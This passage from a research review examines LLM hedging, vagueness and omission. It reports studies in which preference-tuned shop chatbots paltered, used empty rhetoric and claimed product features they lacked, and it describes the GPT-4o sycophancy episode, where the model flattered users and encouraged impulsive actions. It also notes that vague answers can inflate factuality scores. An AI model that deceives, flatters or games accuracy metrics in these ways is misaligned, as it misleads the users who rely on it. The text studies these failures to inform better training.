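Deleting a doubtful claim also removes any part of it the model was confident about. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, point out that a model may be unsure of the exact day Amelia Earhart was born but confident about the year. Their method has the model rate its confidence in each claim. If the rating is too low, the model writes a series of vaguer versions and keeps the most specific one with a high enough rating. It deletes the claim only if none qualifies.

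To measure what this loses, they estimate how far each claim narrows down the possibilities. For example, if we know only that the bridge opened in the twentieth century, "1987" narrows 100 possible years to one, and "the late 1980s" narrows them to about five. On a logarithmic scale, the two dates carry 6.6 and 4.3 bits of information, so the vague date keeps about two thirds of the information that deleting the date would lose.

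Across five models and two sets of questions, making claims vaguer gave a better balance between errors and lost information than deleting them. The improvement was up to 35.6% on a measure that averages the error rate over different amounts of retained information.

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) makes claims vaguer to meet a target error rate. The system asks the model the same question 100 times, groups the different answers, and writes a statement broad enough to cover several of them. When asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the model first answered Kyiv, which was wrong. A vaguer answer, central or eastern Ukraine, was also wrong. The answer was correct only after the system widened it to a major cultural centre anywhere in Ukraine.

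Llama 3 8B, with no added knowledge, scored higher for factual accuracy on SimpleQA than the much stronger GPT-4o by giving vaguer answers. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) warns that vagueness alone can make a weak system seem trustworthy, and recommends reporting how specific the claims are as well as how many are supported.

Models can also learn this behaviour through training. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 3,800 examples of claims rewritten to be less specific. When they used it to rewrite claims from biographies, a larger share was supported. A few thousand edits that replace exact claims with vague ones might be enough to change how a model writes.

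### Saying less where the model knows less

Piché, Milios and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection*, train a model to match how much it says to how much it knows. Their reward gives 1 point for each true claim, deducts λ points for each false one, and gives 0 for declining to answer. The developer chooses a target accuracy ρ and sets λ to ρ/(1 − ρ). As in the break-even rule for omissions, including a claim then raises the expected reward only if its probability of being true is above ρ.

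The target determines which of the two earlier replies scores higher. The long reply had 16 true claims out of 20, and the short one had five out of five. With a target of 50%, λ is 1, so the long reply gets 16 − 4 = 12 points and the short one gets 5. With a target of 80%, λ is 4, so the long reply gets 16 − (4 × 4) = 0 points and the short one still gets 5.

Piché and colleagues trained the model without outside evidence. They had it write several replies to the same request and estimate how likely each claim was to be true from how well it agreed with the other replies. The model then rewrote its answer using the claims that met the target. The researchers added a refusal to the set of replies, scored them all, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the best reply to the worst.

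The tests covered biographies and historical events. A trained Llama 2 7B made more claims than Llama 2 70B, a model ten times its size, and was at least as accurate. The trained model also made fewer false claims on both familiar and obscure topics. One weakness of the method is that a model may repeat the same mistake in every reply. If it always gives 1987 as the year a bridge opened, its replies will agree even if the year is wrong.

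### Telling caution from evasion

A cautious model and an evasive one can have the same precision, so a developer needs to check which claims the model has dropped or made vaguer. If the model has learned useful caution, these should be the claims that were most likely to be wrong.

To test whether training mainly removes or weakens false claims, the developer can give the same new questions to the model before and after training and match up the claims in the two sets of replies. The developer then checks whether each claim that disappeared or became vaguer was false. If these claims were false much more often than the original model's claims in general, the training has made the model selective. If they were false about as often, the model is dropping or weakening claims regardless of whether they are true.

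Suppose the original model makes 100 exact claims, 20 of them false, and that making a false claim vaguer makes it true half the time. One trained model makes only its low-confidence claims vaguer, while another makes every claim vaguer.

| Invented example | Blurs doubtful claims | Blurs everything |
|---|---|---|
| Claims made vaguer | 20 | 100 |
| Of these, originally false | 16 (80%) | 20 (20%) |
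| False claims after training | 12 | 10 |
| Precision after training | 88% | 90% |
| True claims that are still exact | 76 | 0 |

Both models still make 100 claims, and the one that blurs everything scores higher on precision, detail level and F1@K. The test distinguishes them by the share of blurred claims that had been false. That share is 80% for the selective model, four times the original rate of 20%, and 20% for the other model.

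Wang and colleagues did not match individual claims, but their totals allow a rough version of this test for omissions. On LongFact, Qwen's replies lost about 7.9 claims each, of which about 1.9, or 24%, were false. Only 10% of the original claims were false, so the model removed false claims at a higher rate than chance would predict. But it still removed about three true claims for every false one, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false claim would do.

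For KnowRL's released model, the numbers are too small to tell whether it kept more right answers than chance would predict. The original model attempted 449 of the 500 questions and got nine right. The trained model attempted 35. If those were a random sample of the 449, the expected number of right answers would be about 0.7. It got two right, which could be luck.

A model trained on users' deletions might well fail the test. If people cut mostly for length, the claims it learned to omit would be no more likely to be false than the ones it kept. The developer could also ask the model about facts it has left out. If it omits the bridge's opening date from a paragraph but gives the right year when asked, it has learned to omit a fact it can state correctly. That might suit Ana, but not someone who needed the date and didn't think to ask.

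The test also needs to check claims with a different method from the one used in training. Suppose the developer trains the model with search software that can't find certain true facts, then uses the same software to check the claims that the model has dropped. The software would label those facts as unsupported both times, so the model would seem better than it is at dropping false claims while keeping true ones.

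## Whether preference tuning makes models hedge

Research on how preference tuning affects hedging seems contradictory. One experiment found that the tuning made models vaguer. Other studies found that human raters, and the reward models used in their place, penalise expressions of doubt, which should make models sound more certain.

Preference tuning could easily discourage hedges that help readers and encourage hedges that protect unsupported claims. If an assistant writes "I'm not sure when the bridge opened," readers know to look up the date. If it writes "The bridge may be one of the finest in the region," it makes an attractive suggestion without evidence, and the word "may" makes the sentence hard to fault.

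### A shopping assistant trained to satisfy customers

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares two small open models from Meta, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after preference tuning. Its title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for its truth.

The tuned models came from an earlier paper by much the same team, *RLHS* by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025). In its main setting, the model acts as a chatbot for an online shop. It has a list of features for three products, such as televisions, while the customer sees only the prices and asks about one feature. All the training feedback came from a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, rather than from people. The larger model played the customer and chose the better of two conversations, 10,000 times in all, each time before learning whether the product it had picked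 had the feature.

*Machine Bullshit* then used OpenAI's o3-mini model to label four kinds of misleading language in the replies. Weasel words are vague qualifiers, as in "may help improve results in some cases". Empty rhetoric is attractive language with no substance. Paltering is using true statements to mislead, such as describing an investment fund's strong past returns without mentioning its high risks. Unverified claims are assertions without evidence. The table shows how much each increased after preference tuning on three sets of test questions.

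| | Marketplace (the online shop) | BullshitEval (100 kinds of assistant) | Political Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

(The paper's text doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases.)

Vague wording and unsupported claims increased together. If the models had simply learned to drop any claim that somebody might fault, vague wording might have increased, but unsupported claims should have become rarer. The simulated customer couldn't check claims before choosing, so a model wasn't penalized for inventing a feature.

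The labels are somewhat uncertain. In two studies with 1,200 and 300 participants, people hardly agreed about which replies were misleading, with agreement scores between 0.03 and 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But o3-mini matched the majority view 70% to 90% of the time.

### Fewer admissions of not knowing

Liang and colleagues also ran a test that didn't depend on these labels. They varied whether the chatbot knew that the cheapest of the three products had the feature the customer wanted, knew that it lacked the feature, or had no information about it. A language model then classified what the chatbot told the customer. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8b before and after tuning.

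| What the chatbot knew | Replied that the product has the feature | Left it uncertain | Replied that the product lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| No information | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

When the chatbot had no information, it left the matter uncertain 62.3% of the time before tuning and 9.7% after. Averaged over the three cases, uncertain replies fell from about 32% to 6%. The model therefore gave a definite answer to the customer's question much more often, even though it used more weasel words.

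In one of the paper's examples, both happen in the same reply. A customer needed a television with an OLED screen, and the chatbot's information didn't specify the screen type for two of the three televisions. Before tuning, Llama-2-7b told the customer this. After tuning, it replied that the two televisions "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks". The researchers classify this as empty rhetoric, but it also contains a hedge, "could potentially", and it replaced a plain admission that the information was missing.

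The tuned model could still often identify the right answer. The researchers asked it about the same features in multiple-choice form and recorded *p*, the probability it gave to a statement being true. They then calculated what they call the Bullshit Index:

1 − |*r*|

*r* is the correlation between *p* and whether the model makes the claim to the customer. The index is 0 if the model's claims follow its own probabilities perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated. A model that always claimed the opposite would also score 0. Tuning raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model had mainly stopped reporting the facts, rather than become confused about them.

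They also estimated how much each kind of language harmed customers. An outcome was worth −1 if the customer bought a product that lacked the required feature, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 if the product had the feature, with the maximum for the lowest available price. Weasel words lowered this value by 0.15 before tuning, other things being equal, but had no significant effect afterward. The harm from paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89, while the harm from unverified claims stayed just over 0.5.

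The worst damage came from true statements that left out something important. Factuality training that checks claims one at a time would miss such omissions, because each claim in the reply can be well supported.

### Feedback after the purchase

The shop experiment is an extreme case. The chatbot had information the customer could not see, and its reward depended only on the customer's satisfaction, not on accuracy. The models are also small and old.

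*RLHS* suggests that the timing of the feedback was the main problem. When the simulated customer judged the conversation immediately, training raised satisfaction ratings but lowered the real value of purchases, which eventually became negative on average. The researchers then had the customer buy a product and find out whether it had the required feature before giving feedback. Training on this feedback raised both satisfaction and the value of purchases.

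In one example, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three had. The model trained on immediate feedback replied that two of them did, and the model trained on later feedback replied that none did. People in an online study also made better purchases and were more satisfied when they used models trained on later feedback.

Both models in this experiment learned from preferences, but preference tuning made a model misleading only when the person choosing could not yet check the claims. Many people who choose between two replies about an unfamiliar bridge can't check the claims either.

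### How raters and reward models treat doubt

The evidence that human preferences discourage models from expressing uncertainty comes from older models. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined datasets of human choices that developers use for preference tuning, and found that people were biased against replies that expressed uncertainty. They also tested nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, on multiple-choice questions and found that the models rarely expressed uncertainty unless prompted to.

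Yet the hedges carried some information. When the researchers asked the models how certain they were, the models were right in 53% of the answers they marked as certain and 32% of those they hedged. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

Hedges also affected whether readers relied on an answer. In a separate study, 25 people saw questions about the capitals of little-known countries, along with only the opening words of an AI system's answer. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time, whether it began with an expression of certainty or was a plain statement. When it began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Training that removes hedges may therefore make readers less likely to check answers.

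Developers often use people's choices between replies to train a reward model, which scores new replies by how much people would probably like them. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models by adding confidence scores to replies. The models tended to give higher rewards to replies with higher confidence scores, whether people had originally chosen or rejected them.

Recent reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the leader on a standard ranking. They compared plain answers, such as "The answer is 1987", with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model, they argue, should rank the possibilities in this order:

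1. a right answer stated plainly
2. a right answer with a hedge
3. a wrong answer with a hedge
4. a wrong answer stated plainly

All five reward models tended to prefer the unhedged wrong answer to the hedged wrong one. Their accuracy at picking the right answer over a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged.

A similar break-even rule applies to hedges as to omissions. If a hedge lowers the score of a right answer by *h* and raises the score of a wrong answer by *k*, plain wording scores higher on average when the answer's chance of being right is above *k*/(*h* + *k*). But in the study, hedging usually lowered the reward models' scores for wrong answers too, making *k* negative. When *k* is negative, plain wording scores higher on average however unlikely the answer is to be right, so the scores never favor expressing doubt this way.

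Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining. They compared a reward model's internal activity on hedged and plain answers, averaged the difference, and removed that component before the model calculated its score. Each reward model then preferred plain wording on questions where it had ranked the right answer above the wrong one, and hedged wording on the others.

They also found a bias towards short replies. Developers had trained most of the newer reward models on data selected to stop them favouring long replies, and some of these models now preferred a short wrong solution to a mathematics problem over a long right one. A chat model trained with these models' scores might learn to leave things out even if no user had ever deleted them.

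These tests of hedging used a single stock phrase in front of short answers, so they don't show how reward models treat an approximate date such as "the late 1980s" or a "may" in the middle of a paragraph. AI graders favour hedges in some kinds of writing. In Liao and colleagues' experiment with computer science papers, described earlier, AI reviewers gave lower scores after the researchers removed unsupported qualifications. A model could learn to answer questions too confidently and to write cautious academic prose, if each scores well.

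### Thumbs-up buttons and flattery in GPT-4o

The best-known failure of feedback from real users was an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. After OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025, the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

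OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can favour agreeable replies, and the company believes this reward, together with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't isolate how much the ratings contributed.

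Tests before the release didn't reveal the problem. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive results from users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted earlier the same week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

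Neither post reports how often the model hedged or how many checkable claims it made. Flattery could decrease or increase hedging, since a sycophantic model might agree outright with a user's mistake or soften a correction until the user hardly notices it. The episode is more useful as evidence about who gives the feedback, because the immediate ratings came from real users rather than paid raters and still appear to have rewarded replies that were pleasant instead of good.

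### How often current models guess

Current chat models vary widely in how often they guess when they don't know an answer, which suggests that preference tuning doesn't always teach models to hide doubt. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of factual questions on 42 topics, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The firm released a revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026.

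The test's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate ranges from 0% for a model that always admits it doesn't know to 100% for one that always guesses and is never partly right. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in late October, reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

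The rate can mislead when it is given without the number of right answers. The table gives approximate shares of all questions, some calculated from the firm's published scores. The overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
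| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest overall score, 67. It guesses wrongly on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right, but it has fewer of those questions. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses λ points, Fable scores 79 − 12λ and Carbon scores 58 − 5λ. Carbon is therefore the better choice only if a mistake does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

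These results don't show what causes the differences. The models differ in size, training data, rewards and default settings, and Artificial Analysis tests only the finished products. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11% at high reasoning effort but 4% at medium effort, so a setting that users can change also affects the rate. Kalai and colleagues' explanation, that developers aim for high scores on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", could account for much of the guessing even if human preferences played no part.

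A high rate can also fall from one model to the next. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which was at least as accurate. OpenAI's training for GPT-6 Astra, whatever it involved, produced a model that guessed much less.

The test is also a poor measure of omissions, because when a model doesn't answer a direct question, the omission is obvious. A model can apparently leave out more facts without guessing less often. On a separate test of questions about software, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol and was more likely to leave out key facts. But its hallucination rate was 55%, close to the 54% that Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives for GPT-6.1 Sol on the earlier version of the test.

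### What a choice hides and an edit shows

A choice between two replies gives the developer one verdict on everything in them. Suppose a rater compares two paragraphs about the bridge. One is crisp but has no opening date, while the other has the date but rambles. Reward models commonly assume that people choose reply A over reply B with probability

σ(*r*_A − *r*_B)

where σ is the function from the DPO formula and *r* is how good each reply seems to the rater. If crisp writing is worth 1 point to the rater and the date 0.4, the undated paragraph is ahead by 0.6 and wins about 65% of the time. Each time it wins, training makes the dated paragraph less likely, although the rater would have liked the date.

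With enough comparisons, the developer can separate raters' reactions to dates from their reactions to rambling, as long as dates appear equally often in crisp and rambling replies. But dates may well be more common in rambling replies, because a reply with more facts is usually longer and has more room to ramble. Preference tuning could then teach a model to omit facts even though raters were objecting to the writing.

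Editing avoids some of the limits of choosing between two replies. A user who likes the date in a reply but not the rambling can cut the rambling and keep the date. If both replies give the wrong year, a rater can only choose between them, while a user who edits can type the correct year.

Choices have an advantage over deletions, however, because they can reveal omissions. A rater who sees a paragraph that includes a date beside one that doesn't can notice the missing date, even if a user who saw only the second paragraph would not. A developer worried that training on deletions will teach a model to leave facts out could therefore show raters the draft and the shortened version side by side, without saying which came first, and ask which would be more useful to someone who wanted to learn about the bridge.

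Users may also judge expressions of doubt differently from paid raters, because users bear the consequences when a confident reply is wrong and raters don't. The clinicians at Irvine were responsible for their notes, and they reduced the certainty of drafts more often than they increased it, sometimes for legal protection. Edits by people in that position could counteract the raters' bias against doubt, though edits by novelists who object to "seemed to" probably wouldn't.

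But users may delete even a hedge that helps them. Suppose an assistant drafts an email with the sentence "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the bridge opened in 1987." The user looks up the year, finds it is right and deletes the first seven words because the recipient doesn't need them. The hedge was useful because it made the user check, yet the edit triple records it as unwanted text. The placeholders for prices in business forms had the same problem, since people always replaced them.

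"It opened in the late 1980s" is much more likely to survive, because it reads like finished prose. If users often edit in this way, training on their edits would discourage open admissions of doubt but not vague claims. That would resemble what happened to the shop chatbot, though for a different reason. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the result would probably depend on whether the developer counts a deleted warning as an error.

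People can also finish a text for their own use without finding out whether it was right. Most people edit a draft before they send it, so they judge it without knowing the consequences, much like the simulated customer who chose before the purchase. If Chloe publishes her paragraph and a reader points out two weeks later that the bridge opened in 1989, the developer's record still contains an empty edit. A document editor that stores later revisions could capture her correction, which would be better evidence about the date than her original decision to leave it alone.
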